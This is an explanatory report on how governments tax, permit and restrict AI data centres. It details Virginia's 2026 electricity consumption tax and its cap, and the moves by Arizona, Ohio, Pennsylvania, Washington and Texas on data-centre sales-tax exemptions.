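# Taxing, permitting and restricting data centres and computing power, and the case against slowing AI development at home

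## What data centres are and how governments can tax, permit or restrict them

A data centre is a building or site that houses servers together with their power supply and cooling. Companies have run data centres for decades to store records and serve websites. The AI data centres built since about 2024 differ mainly in their chips, which specialise in the arithmetic used to train AI models and run them for users. Compute, the industry's word for this computing power, is one of the largest costs of AI development, and almost all of it is in buildings that need land, permits and a lot of electricity. Governments can tax, delay or refuse each of these. Many US states, counties and towns have begun to do so, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI itself.

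### What a site contains and what shows from outside

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of the largest AI sites, counts a group of buildings as one data centre if they are near each other (usually within 10 km), share an owner or operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. The basic unit of a data centre is the rack, a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator. One current model is the GB300 NVL72, which the chip designer NVIDIA developed and the server maker Lenovo sells. It holds 72 AI chips, 36 ordinary processors, and switches that let the AI chips work as a single machine. Liquid cooling removes about 90% of its heat.

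The equipment needed to remove that heat makes an AI data centre hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features distinguish one from a warehouse in satellite images: large cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts count and measure the fans to estimate how much power the computers inside use. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Much of the remaining information comes from permits. Diesel generators pollute, so they need an air-quality permit, and the application often gives the number and size of the generators, the site plan and the owner's name. By December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with an uncertainty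 range of 30% to 79%.

Software lacks the physical footprint of a data centre. Anyone with access to a trained model can copy its files, and people can share a better training method in conversation. This difference is one reason why people who want international rules on AI focus on hardware. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes satellite images as one way to check that countries keep to future agreements.

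The method has gaps. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling equipment outside, and many sites below 100 megawatts go undetected. Outsiders also usually can't tell which company rents the chips in a building. So a government can estimate how much compute a site holds far more easily than it can learn whether the chips are training a powerful new model or answering customers' questions.

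### How many chips 100 megawatts can run

A megawatt (MW) measures the rate of power use, and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the energy used in an hour at a rate of one kilowatt. Permit and grid rules usually use megawatts because wires and generators have to handle peak demand, while utilities and tax collectors charge by the kilowatt-hour. A 100 MW site running at full power all year would use 876 million kWh. Epoch AI puts typical average use at 60–80% of capacity, or about 525–700 million kWh a year for a site of that size.

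To work out how many chips such a site can run, start with the overhead. Engineers divide a site's total power by the power that reaches its computing equipment and call the result power usage effectiveness, or PUE. At peak load Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, so between 71 and 83 of the 100 MW reach the computers. A GB300 rack draws 135 kW by Lenovo's specification, or 1.875 kW for each of its 72 chips, including each chip's share of the processors and switches in the rack. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment. The sum is then:

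chips = site power ÷ (PUE × rack power per chip × 1.14)

This gives about 39,000 chips at a PUE of 1.2, or about 33,000 at 1.4. A cautious engineer who sized the site for the rack's peak draw of 155 kW would install about 29,000 to 34,000. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, so the site would cost around $3 billion, about two thirds of it for servers and networking.

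The answer will soon be out of date. NVIDIA is moving its next generation, Vera Rubin, into full production, and *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, puts a 72-chip rack of that type at roughly 190 to 230 kW. The same site would then hold only 20,000 to 28,000 chips. But NVIDIA says that training takes a quarter as many Rubin chips as chips from the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, so the smaller number would do far more work. A limit in megawatts is therefore a loose limit on compute, and it gets looser with every generation. Among the largest sites, for example, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, draws more power than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,037 MW against 946 MW), but Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has about 50% more compute per megawatt.

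### The scale of building in 2026

The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have 19.6 GW of capacity, including cooling and other overhead, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Most of the sites are in the United States, with 14 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

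Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at as much as $828 billion, including chips and other infrastructure as well as buildings. According to Epoch AI, investment in data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share.

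The most careful estimate of American data centres' electricity use is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), which modelled consumption from the number of servers that manufacturers ship. It estimates that data centres of all kinds used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kWh), or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Its central forecast for 2030 is 11.8%, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, worked from construction projects instead and got 9% to 17%. The two methods roughly agree, which makes the forecasts somewhat more credible, although both would miss a sudden change in the market.

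Worldwide the share is much smaller. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, twice the 2025 figure but only around 3% of global electricity demand (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). But this demand is spread very unevenly. In Oregon, data centres' share of electricity use rose from about 3% to about 23% in a decade (Fortune, *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use*, 2026). This concentration helps to explain why towns and states have acted before national governments.

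Shortages, as well as policy, limit how fast data centres can be built. The IEA describes shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and the memory that AI chips need, and expects the memory shortage to last at least through the end of 2027. If a project is already waiting two years for a turbine, a one-year wait for a permit may not delay it any further.

### From site to operation

An American project passes through five steps, though developers often pursue several at once.

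The first is land. A city or county uses zoning rules to decide what an owner may build where, and it can delay a data centre, attach conditions or turn it down. It has the most freedom where a project needs a discretionary permit, which officials may refuse on their own judgement. Where the rules list data centres as an ordinary permitted use, officials must approve any project that meets the criteria. Some local governments have adopted a moratorium, a temporary halt to new permits or construction, usually while they write rules. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a count of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centres. Local governments get these powers from their state, so a state can widen them, override them or impose its own halt. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in 2026, but the governor vetoed it (Bernard 2026, *Data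 Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*). The federal government has little say over private land, except where a project needs a federal permit.

Data centres also need environmental permits. State or local agencies issue most air permits under standards set by the federal Clean Air Act, and states generally control the right to draw water. A project that fills wetlands may need federal approval as well. An agency can refuse a permit, but delay is more common, and a long review can matter almost as much as a refusal to a company that plans to open in under two years.

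Grid connection is the step with the most complicated division of authority. Utilities class a data centre as a large load, meaning a customer big enough to need its own connection study and rules. It joins an interconnection queue of projects waiting for permission to connect. State utility commissions oversee the local utility and set the rates its customers pay. They can demand deposits or minimum payments from a data centre before the utility builds anything. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission governs interstate transmission and wholesale power. It is less clear which regulator has authority when a customer is large enough to connect directly to the high-voltage network. Planners also struggle to predict how much power a site will need. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that data centres use only about half of the connection capacity they request. If a utility builds for the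 full request and the demand never comes, other customers may have to pay for the idle equipment.

Some developers avoid the queue by building gas-fired power plants on site. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of such plants may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. It calculates that a reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site's demand. Building on site also requires further permits. In 2026, Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reported that New Mexico had blocked a gas pipeline meant for a 2.45 GW on-site plant at one of OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate data centres.

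Most of the money is spent at the fourth step, equipment purchase. States can levy sales tax on servers, but many have exempted data centres. On the $3 billion site above, a 6% tax on $2 billion of hardware would come to $120 million, and the operator would owe much of it again each time it replaced the chips. A company does not ordinarily need a licence to buy chips for its own American site, so governments usually have no licence to refuse. The federal government can put tariffs on imported hardware, and it can use export controls to require a licence for sales abroad or forbid them. States have no comparable power over foreign trade.

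Once the site is operating, local governments collect property tax, states can tax the electricity it uses, and utility commissions can revise the rates it pays. Air permits limit how long the backup generators may run. National governments, and some states, can also regulate the AI models themselves, for instance with obligations that apply above a set amount of training compute. Outright refusal is rare at this stage because the owner has already spent the money, which makes the site much harder to stop, though easier to tax.

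In Singapore and Ireland, by contrast, national bodies set the terms of grid connection, so one decision can cover the whole country.

### Four aims

Governments use these powers for at least four purposes: to raise revenue, to keep data centres from pushing up other customers' electricity bills, to limit pollution, noise and water use, and to slow the development of AI. The last is the rarest in legislation. Bernard, who tracks data-centre bills for an environmental justice group, counted 473 in state legislatures in 2026 and judged that almost 90% aimed to tackle or investigate problems that data centres bring. Only 11% offered new or larger incentives, down from 32% in an earlier count. He writes that worry about AI as a product motivates some local activists but is almost entirely absent from state bills. It appears more often in Congress, where at least 13 of 43 data-centre bills mention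 artificial intelligence in their titles.

A measure that serves one aim may fail another. With an illustrative tax of one cent per kWh, the 100 MW site would pay about $6 million a year at 70% average use. Its $2 billion of hardware costs $400 million a year when spread over the five-year life that Smith and colleagues assume for AI servers. A tax that small would raise steady revenue but hardly slow anyone. A moratorium raises nothing and forgoes future property tax, but it may protect a strained local grid. Whether it slows AI depends on relocation, the movement of planned investment to another state or country. Rules that make data centres supply their own power shield other customers, but expose neighbours to exhaust if the power comes from gas turbines.

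Data centres can raise or lower electricity bills. The IEA explains that a large new customer can raise prices where supply is tight by forcing expensive investment, but can lower prices where there is spare power by spreading fixed costs over more sales. A restriction that protects households in one region could therefore cost them money in another. On the pace of AI, Bernard expects that studies, modest regulation and smaller tax breaks may do little to slow construction.

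Opponents of stricter measures argue that limits on AI development at home would hold back a country's own companies while a rival, usually China, kept building. The rival could then catch up or take the lead, gaining economic and military advantages.

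## Virginia's tax on the electricity data centres use

American states have a version of this argument in which the rival is another state, and Virginia's legislators spent the first half of 2026 debating it. Virginia has more than 600 data centres and is the world's largest market for them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). It reached that position partly by giving data centres a tax break. In June the legislators kept the tax break and added a temporary tax of 1.1 cents on every kilowatt-hour that data centres use.

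### The exemption and its cost

Virginia charges no sales tax on the servers, software, chillers and backup generators that qualifying data centres buy. Qualifying generally requires an investment of at least $150 million, at least 50 new jobs at 1.5 times the prevailing average wage, and a signed agreement with the state's economic development agency (Wingfield 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). Replacement equipment is also exempt. The exemption runs until mid-2035, and operators that invest and hire enough can extend it to 2040 or 2050.

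The cost of the exemption has grown with the industry. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, which audits state programmes for the legislature, found that companies saved $928.6 million in fiscal 2023. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) gives later figures, which operators reported and the department did not check. Operators reported saving $1.29 billion in fiscal 2024 and $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended in June 2025. They also reported investing $48.6 billion in fiscal 2025, including $33.2 billion on exempt equipment and software, and adding 1,610 jobs.

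The auditor's total for the five years to June 2025 is just over $4.05 billion, according to Scott's *Data center sales tax break cost state $4 billion over 5 years* (2026). That is less than the sum of the three annual figures above, most likely because the department counts lost local revenue as well as the state's. Those five years of savings still made up 60% of all the business incentives the auditor counted over a decade. The auditor's staff estimated that the exemption brought back 22 cents in state taxes per dollar, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026), though that leaves out local property tax.

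### The budget dispute

In February 2026 the Senate's budget committee voted to end the exemption on 1 January 2027, eight and a half years early. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January* described the committee's leaders as unwilling to change the date. The senators wanted to spend the money on tax rebates for Virginians that October (VPM News, 2026). The House of Delegates wanted to extend the exemption and attach environmental conditions.

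Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office, so the dispute was among Democrats. Governor Abigail Spanberger and the House leaders objected that early repeal would amount to breaking a contract and could damage Virginia's reputation with businesses. Their objection had some merit, because companies had signed agreements with a state agency and planned around a date in 2035. Louise Lucas, who chairs the Senate committee and led the push for repeal, thought that companies worth trillions of dollars could afford to pay, and that Democrats would lose public support by defending them.

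The legislature adjourned in March with no budget. On 12 June, with less than three weeks left before the state's first government shutdown, House negotiators offered a new plan, which Spanberger endorsed. It dropped the negotiators' own environmental standards and left the whole question to a commission, as WTOP News' *New House budget strips environmental standards for data centers in Va* (2026) reported.

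Four days later the Senate countered with a fee on diesel generators. Data centres would keep the exemption but pay between $35 and $45 per kilowatt of generator output, depending on capacity and emission standards. Committee staff expected the fee to raise $582 million in the first fiscal year, when it would apply for only six months, and $1.2 billion in the second. After the hearing, an official of the electrical workers' union, which wanted the exemption extended, said the fee could hurt the industry as much as repealing the exemption would, Bloomberg Law reported.

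The two sides settled on 19 June, and the legislature passed the budget on 22 June. The House and the governor kept the exemption, and the Senate got a tax on electricity that would raise at most $1.2 billion over two years, about two thirds of what it had hoped to raise from the generators. Spanberger calls the plan a compromise that will "ensure this industry pays its fair share" in Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026). The deal also required state agencies to write noise rules for data centres, identify areas short of cooling water, and collect data on the sites' electricity contracts, Jarvis reported.

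The industry had defended its tax break for years by threatening to build elsewhere. According to Aton (2026), in *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, that threat worked less well in 2026 because other states had begun to consider their own restrictions and moratoriums, and the Senate's Democrats bet that the companies had fewer places to go.

### Who pays, and on what

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) is a single item in the state budget. It took effect on 1 July 2026 and expires with the two-year budget on 30 June 2028. The rate is $0.011 per kWh on all the electricity a data centre uses, for cooling as well as computing.

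The tax defines a data centre broadly, as any facility that has at least one megawatt of power and cooling equipment and whose primary services are storing, managing and processing digital data. It excludes facilities that mainly provide internet access or communication services such as telephone calls. A site that stores a bank's records owes the same rate as one that trains a new AI model, and the item doesn't mention AI. The wording therefore offers little support for the law firm Greenberg Traurig's conclusion, in *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption*, that the exclusion shows legislators were mainly aiming at AI.

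Anyone who owns, operates or occupies a data centre counts as an operator, so one building can have several operators. When it does, the one responsible for the electricity account pays the tax. The utility puts the tax on the bill as a separate line and passes the money to the State Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator. In colocation sites, where many companies rent space for their own servers, the account holder owes the tax but may recover it from its tenants. The Uptime Institute, which advises the industry, suggests that operators check whether their contracts and meters allow this.

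Operators who generate their own power pay the same rate, so a developer who builds a gas plant on site to avoid the interconnection queue still owes the tax. So does one who builds a solar farm, which surprised Greenberg Traurig's lawyers because emissions are among the main complaints about data centres. Operators who generate their own power report their use to the state's environmental agency every quarter and pay the commission every month. The rate is the same at all times of day and year, so operators get no reward for using less when the grid is under strain.

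### The cap and the refunds

A 100 MW site that ran at full load all year would owe about $9.6 million. At the more typical 60–80% of capacity, it would owe $5.8 million to $7.7 million.

The state may keep only $600 million a year. At $0.011 per kWh, the tax reaches that limit when Virginia's data centres together use about 54.5 billion kWh in a year, an average load of roughly 6.2 GW. That is 28% of the electricity that Smith and colleagues estimate all American data centres used in 2024. Anything the state collects beyond $600 million goes into a separate fund, and in the next fiscal year the commission returns it, minus its administrative costs, in proportion to what each operator paid. In Greenberg Traurig's example, the state collects $650 million and a company that paid 1% of the total gets $500,000 back. The state pays no interest on the excess, which it holds for some months.

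Once total use passes 54.5 billion kWh, the effective rate is simply $600 million divided by the total. The table ignores administrative costs.

| Total use (billion kWh) | State collects | State refunds | Effective rate per kWh | Net cost to a 100 MW site at full load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54.5 | $600 million | none | 1.10 cents | $9.6 million |
| 60 | $660 million | $60 million | 1.00 cent | $8.8 million |
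| 70 | $770 million | $170 million | 0.86 cents | $7.5 million |
| 80 | $880 million | $280 million | 0.75 cents | $6.6 million |
| 100 | $1.1 billion | $500 million | 0.60 cents | $5.3 million |

Once the tax reaches its $600 million cap, the industry as a whole pays nothing extra when it grows. Suppose Virginia's data centres use 60 billion kWh a year and a company opens new sites that draw a constant 1 GW. The effective rate falls from 1.00 cent to 0.87 cents per kWh, which saves an existing 100 MW site $1.1 million a year. The new company does pay some tax, but a large operator pays less than the effective rate for each extra kWh, because its growth also lowers the rate on the electricity it already uses. A company with a fifth of the state's data-centre electricity use would pay 20% less than the effective rate for each extra kWh.

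The cap also limits the state's dependence on data centre growth. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, points out that the new revenue helps to lower insurance costs for 200,000 Virginians. This could give the state a stake in more data centres being built. But once total use reaches 54.5 billion kWh, further building adds nothing to the state's receipts from this tax unless a later legislature raises the cap.

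### Whether the tax could slow building

The tax is noticeable compared with the price of power. If a company paid 8 cents per kWh, for example, the tax would raise its electricity cost by almost 14%. The rise would be 18% at 6 cents and 11% at 10 cents.

But electricity is a small part of what an AI data centre costs. At full load, the 100 MW site described earlier would pay about $250 in tax per chip per year, which adds 2.4% to the yearly cost of the hardware. The state's totals give a similar result, since $600 million is 1.8% of what operators spent on exempt equipment in fiscal 2025.

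The tax also falls well short of cancelling the exemption, taking back at most 31 cents for every dollar the exemption was worth in fiscal 2025. The gap is wider for a new site. The exemption saves the 100 MW site nearly $120 million on its first set of hardware, while the electricity tax would cost it at most just over $19 million over the full two years.

The two measures also fall on different companies. Repeal would have charged companies that bought new equipment, directly raising the cost of expansion. The electricity tax falls on every running site, including old ones whose owners plan to buy nothing. This makes the tax a fairly dependable source of revenue, because owners can't easily move a building full of servers, but it also means the tax does little to slow new construction.

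The tax's short life weakens it further, because a very large site begun in July 2026 might open just as the tax expired. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers read the cap and the expiry date as signs that legislators wanted enough money to balance the budget, not to discourage data centres, and the figures are consistent with that reading. The lawyers contrast the tax with those on cigarettes and alcohol, which generally have no upper limit.

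The tax may modestly improve efficiency. The Uptime Institute calculates that an operator who permanently cuts a site's load by one megawatt saves about $96,000 a year in tax, before refunds. If better cooling lowered the 100 MW site's power usage effectiveness from 1.4 to 1.2 with the same computers running, the load would fall by about 14 MW and the tax by $1.4 million a year. However, the saving on electricity itself would be several times larger, and operators already had that incentive before the tax.

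The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, responded to the deal by predicting that the tax would raise costs and drive away investment and jobs, and said that "Virginia is no longer a reliable partner". Its best argument is about trust and depends little on the size of the bill. A company that builds a data centre commits billions of dollars to a place for decades. The state had promised a tax break until 2035, and it kept the break but found another way to charge the same companies. They can reasonably ask what the next budget will bring, and Wingfield advises operators with long-term plans to allow for further changes in the tax. Fear of later taxes could discourage building in a way that $9.6 million a year would not. However, companies have long accepted large tax bills in Virginia. Sowers (2026), in *Virginia pushes back on data centers*, reports that Loudoun County alone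 expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centres this year, more than twice what the new tax can raise for the whole state.

### Household bills

The revenue goes into the state's general fund, so the tax does not itself lower anyone's electricity bill. The Piedmont Environmental Council's *Virginians’ Electric Bills Are on the Line* made this complaint soon after the budget passed, and urged residents to press the State Corporation Commission to make data centres pay for the infrastructure they need. In August the commission ordered Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, to charge data centres more for transmission lines. *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* (Aton, 2026) reports that the order should move hundreds of millions of dollars in costs away from the public. The order probably matters more than the tax to households worried about their bills. Separately,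 the budget deal put nearly half of the state's revenue from a regional carbon-trading scheme into rebates for electricity customers.

### First collections and the next decision

The first payments, due in September 2026, covered July and August. In October the commission told the Senate's budget committee that the tax should have brought in about $100 million for those two months, but the state had collected only about $26 million (Scott, 2026, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*). At that pace, the tax would raise around $156 million in a full year and the cap would have no effect.

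The shortfall probably reflects problems with collection more than low electricity use. A payment of $26 million corresponds to an average load of about 1.6 GW, which is implausibly low for the largest data-centre market in the world. The tax was new, the commission had 60 days to write its guidelines, and some operators had to work out whether they or someone else owed the money. Officials were still "optimistic" about reaching $600 million a year (Kutner, 2026, *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million*). The forecast may also have been too high, and later monthly returns should show which explanation is right.

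The legislature is again considering whether to keep the exemption. The budget directed a panel of six senators and six delegates to study it and propose ways to raise revenue directly from data centres. The panel's instructions, set out in the Virginia House Appropriations Committee's *Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy*, also cover other states' moratoriums and the effect of AI on employment. WTVR (2026) reported that at the August meeting Lucas still wanted to end the exemption before 2035, while Luke Torian, who leads the House's budget committee, still thought this would harm the state's reputation with business.

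By October some delegates sounded closer to Lucas's position. Vivian Watts, who chairs the House Finance Committee, said "We have leverage we never had before" at a meeting that *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting* (Kutner, 2026) described as tense. The panel has until 15 December 2026 to report its recommendations. It could propose full repeal, which would raise about three times as much as the electricity tax can if companies keep buying as much equipment in Virginia as they did in 2025.

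## States that ended or froze data-centre tax exemptions, and whether taxes move investment

Virginia kept its sales-tax exemption in 2026, but several other states cut or froze theirs. Of the 38 states that offer data centres a tax incentive, 28 considered reducing or ending it that year, according to Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). Far fewer acted, and most of those changed the terms only for new projects.

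### Why the exemption is worth so much

A sales-tax exemption helps a business in proportion to what it spends on taxable goods, and an AI data centre spends most of its money on hardware that it replaces about every five years.

Suppose the 100 MW site described earlier, with $2 billion of hardware, were in Texas, where the state sales tax is 6.25%. Without the exemption, its owner would owe $125 million on the first set of hardware. If the owner spent the same amount again in the fifth and tenth years, the total would reach $375 million over 15 years, or about $640 per chip per year. Virginia's electricity tax would come to roughly $250 per chip per year at full load. The Texas exemption lasts at most 15 years, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*. Texas also waives sales tax on a data centre's electricity, according to Texas Tribune reporting reprinted by 1619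 Education. At 8 cents per kWh and 70% average use, this would save the site only about $3 million a year.

The federal government would bear part of the cost of a repeal. Robinson notes that a 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of data-centre equipment in the first year of use, and sales tax counts as part of that cost. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, a profitable company that paid Texas $125 million would save about $26 million in federal tax, for a net cost of about $99 million.

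In Washington state, the governor's office expected to raise $60 million a year by taxing replacement servers, but expects only a little over $25 million from taxing the purchases that are still exempt. In Wisconsin, state auditors found that four projects would avoid $1.5 billion in sales tax during initial construction and another $369 million later, according to Beecher Local's *States pushing back on data center sales tax breaks* (2026).

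States badly underestimated these costs. Ohio projected $136 million in lost revenue but lost $1.6 billion, according to TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions*. *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026) reported that Texas's exemption cost between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022, more than $150 million in 2023, and at least $1.3 billion in 2026. Legislators had written these exemptions for smaller buildings with cheaper equipment, and most didn't cap the total cost.

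### What the states changed

Arizona froze its tax exemption for new data centres in a budget law that the governor signed on 13 June 2026. From 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2029, the state's commerce authority may not accept applications for new data centres, and no new centre can qualify for the exemption. Centres that had already qualified keep the exemption, which lasts up to ten years, according to KPMG's *This Week in State Tax (TWIST)* (2026). A site that qualified just before the deadline could therefore buy two full sets of chips tax-free.

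Governor Katie Hobbs had wanted a full repeal. Axios' *Bipartisan budget includes Trump tax cuts and data center subsidy moratorium* (2026) puts the saving from the freeze at $57 million through 2029. At a 6% tax rate, that is the tax on less than $1 billion of equipment, about half of what one 100 MW site needs. Either the forecasters expected very few new sites to qualify in those years, or they repeated the mistake Ohio and Texas made.

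Ohio Governor Mike DeWine announced on 27 May that the state would consider no new applications for its data-centre tax exemption, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026). The exemption remains in law and a later governor could reopen it, although TechRadar calls the change a repeal. *Multistate Monitor — States diverge on data center tax incentives* (Leddy, 2026) reports that Illinois and Massachusetts also stopped handling new applications, and that Nebraska's governor closed one of that state's incentive programmes to data centres. Maine passed a law that denies certain incentives to centres opening from August 2026. New Jersey cancelled the half of its $500 million in tax credits that it had not yet awarded, according to The Daily Signal's *States Increasingly Pulling Rug Out From Under Big Tech*.

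Pennsylvania came close to repealing its exemption from the 6% sales tax, which twelve projects receive (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The House voted 197 to 5 in June to end it, after the bill's sponsor, Greg Vitali, argued that developers were proposing so many data centres that the state had no need to pay for more. City & State PA (2026) puts the exemption's expected cost at $188.4 million in the 2026–27 fiscal year, rising to $517 million by 2030. The Senate also passed repeal language, but none had reached the governor by mid-September (Direct Message News, *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031*, 2026). The July budget left the exemption unchanged (PA Chamber, *2026-27 State Budget Recap*, 2026; Huangpu, *Lawmakers up transparency for data centers, leave $2B tax exemption untouched*, 2026). The budget only required sites above 10 MW to disclose their energy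 and water use.

Governor Josh Shapiro had wanted to keep the exemption but limit it to developers who met environmental and disclosure standards. In August he signed an order that makes it much harder to build without meeting strict standards, though Meyer (2026) found in *Bad actors can still skirt Shapiro's new data center rules* that developers could get around it. Some environmental groups had little interest in the tax question. Katie Blume of Conservation Voters of Pennsylvania told Huangpu that repeal would be "the bare minimum", because it would do nothing for clean energy or consumers.

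Washington is removing its exemption in stages. Since 1 July 2026, operators have paid sales tax when they replace old servers, while new data centres have stayed exempt (Plautz, 2026, *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*). Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to tax new centres too, as *Washington state sets its sights on data centers* (Santos, 2026) reported on 30 November. His proposal needs the legislature's approval and comes with rules on power costs, water and disclosure. Drew MacEwen, a Republican state senator, called it a "flashy neon sign" telling businesses they are unwelcome. A coalition of more than 100 organisations said it "falls far short" of the moratorium they want.

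Texas has the most revenue at stake and has not yet changed its law. The comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, expects the exemption to cost $3.2 billion over two years, which Cobler and Mahajan think is probably a vast underestimate. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, has pledged to work with legislators to repeal it, according to MultiState, and the chair of the Senate's finance committee is considering a bill for the session that opens in January 2027.

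Texas knows little about whether companies have met the terms of its exemption. *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing* (Cobler, 2026) reports that 138 data centres had qualified by July 2026, but auditors had examined only 20 and found six out of compliance. At that rate, about 41 of the 138 would be breaking the terms, although 20 audits are too few for a firm estimate, especially if auditors started with the sites they most suspected. The comptroller also refuses to release the savings at each site, citing a state law that protects business information, so outsiders can't compare what a company saved with what it built or how many people it hired.

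### Whether exemptions bring investment

The usual estimate of an exemption's cost is the tax that companies would have paid on the purchases they made. But a state would have collected that tax only if the companies had built there without the exemption. Supporters and opponents of exemptions mostly disagree about how many would have.

Let *s* be the share of exempt investment that would have gone elsewhere without the exemption, *T* the sales tax that the state waives on all of it, and *R* the other taxes that this investment brings in. Ending the exemption gains the state (1 − *s*)*T* from companies that build anyway and loses *sR* from companies that leave. The exemption pays for itself only if

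*s* > *T* ÷ (*T* + *R*)

If the other taxes are worth a quarter of the waived sales tax, more than 80% of the investment must depend on the exemption for it to raise revenue overall. That threshold falls to half if the other taxes are worth the same as the waived tax, and to a quarter if they are worth three times as much. The state gives up most of the sales tax, while counties and school districts often collect much of the property tax, so an exemption can lose money for a state and still bring a county a lot of revenue.

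This is one reason both sides can cite Virginia's legislative auditor. Its figure of 22 cents per dollar counted only state taxes. The Data Center Coalition cites the auditor's broader finding, and a study it commissioned from the accounting firm PwC, to argue that tax revenue and economic benefits together exceeded the sales tax forgone. 李 reports this argument in *美国13州推进取消数据中心税收优惠*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The broader measure includes wages and business income, which matter to residents but aren't state revenue. Both calculations also require a value for *s*, which nobody can observe directly. Companies have an obvious reason to say that a tax break determined where they invested, and comparisons between states have to separate the effect of the tax break from differences in land, power and network connections.

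Critics such as Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, point to the exemptions' high cost. That cost makes it more urgent to know whether the exemptions attract investment, but it doesn't show that the money was wasted. Moore (2026), in *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks*, reports that opponents also cite signs of substantial construction even without tax breaks, which bears more directly on whether the exemptions attract investment.

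Texas offers some evidence for the critics. Its exemption dates from 2013, but it cost the state very little for nearly a decade because companies bought little exempt equipment. The boom came later, with demand for AI. This suggests that an exemption cannot create a boom by itself, although Texas might have received a smaller share of this one without it.

Kentucky offers the strongest evidence that exemptions attract data centres. It created an exemption in 2024 and expanded it in 2025, and the tax lawyer Mark Sommer told Leddy that "dozens" of data centres were coming. But Sommer also credited the state's power grid, roads and airports, and demand was rising across the country in the same years. Kentucky also charges data centres 6% sales tax on energy, plus a 3% school tax in most counties. At an energy price of 6 cents per kWh, the two taxes add 0.54 cents per kWh, about half of Virginia's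 rate, and they evidently haven't kept developers away.

In CPA Practice Advisor's *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are On the Chopping Block*, Nicholas Miller, an analyst at the National Conference of State Legislatures, calls the incentives "one of many factors", alongside the costs of electricity, construction and land. That is probably about right, but when 38 states offer similar breaks, each state gains little advantage from its own, while a state that withdraws alone can put itself at a real disadvantage. A state could therefore sensibly keep its exemption even if the states together would be better off if none offered one.

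The industry also has an argument for exemptions that doesn't depend on whether they affect where companies build. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition points out that 40 states exempt manufacturers' equipment from sales tax. Economists generally favour such exemptions, because a tax on a machine raises the price of what it makes, and customers may then pay sales tax on that higher price. Data-centre operators could reasonably ask for the same treatment. The argument is weaker where a state doesn't tax cloud or AI services, because the state then collects sales tax on neither the equipment nor the services.

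### Does repeal raise costs by 7%?

In August 2026 The Information reported that repeals could add "7% or more to equipment costs". That figure is the tax rate on taxable equipment, so the whole project's cost would usually rise by less. In 李's example of a one-gigawatt site, a 7% tax would raise the equipment bill from about $40 billion to $43 billion.

That $40 billion is much higher than Epoch AI's typical figure, which implies about $20 billion of servers and networking per gigawatt and another $10 billion for everything else. Newer chips or a different definition of a gigawatt may explain some of the gap. The table applies two tax rates to both figures and assumes the remaining $10 billion is untaxed in each case.

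| Equipment per GW | Tax at 6% | Rise in project cost | Tax at 7% | Rise in project cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $1.2 billion | 4.0% | $1.4 billion | 4.7% |
| $40 billion | $2.4 billion | 4.8% | $2.8 billion | 5.6% |

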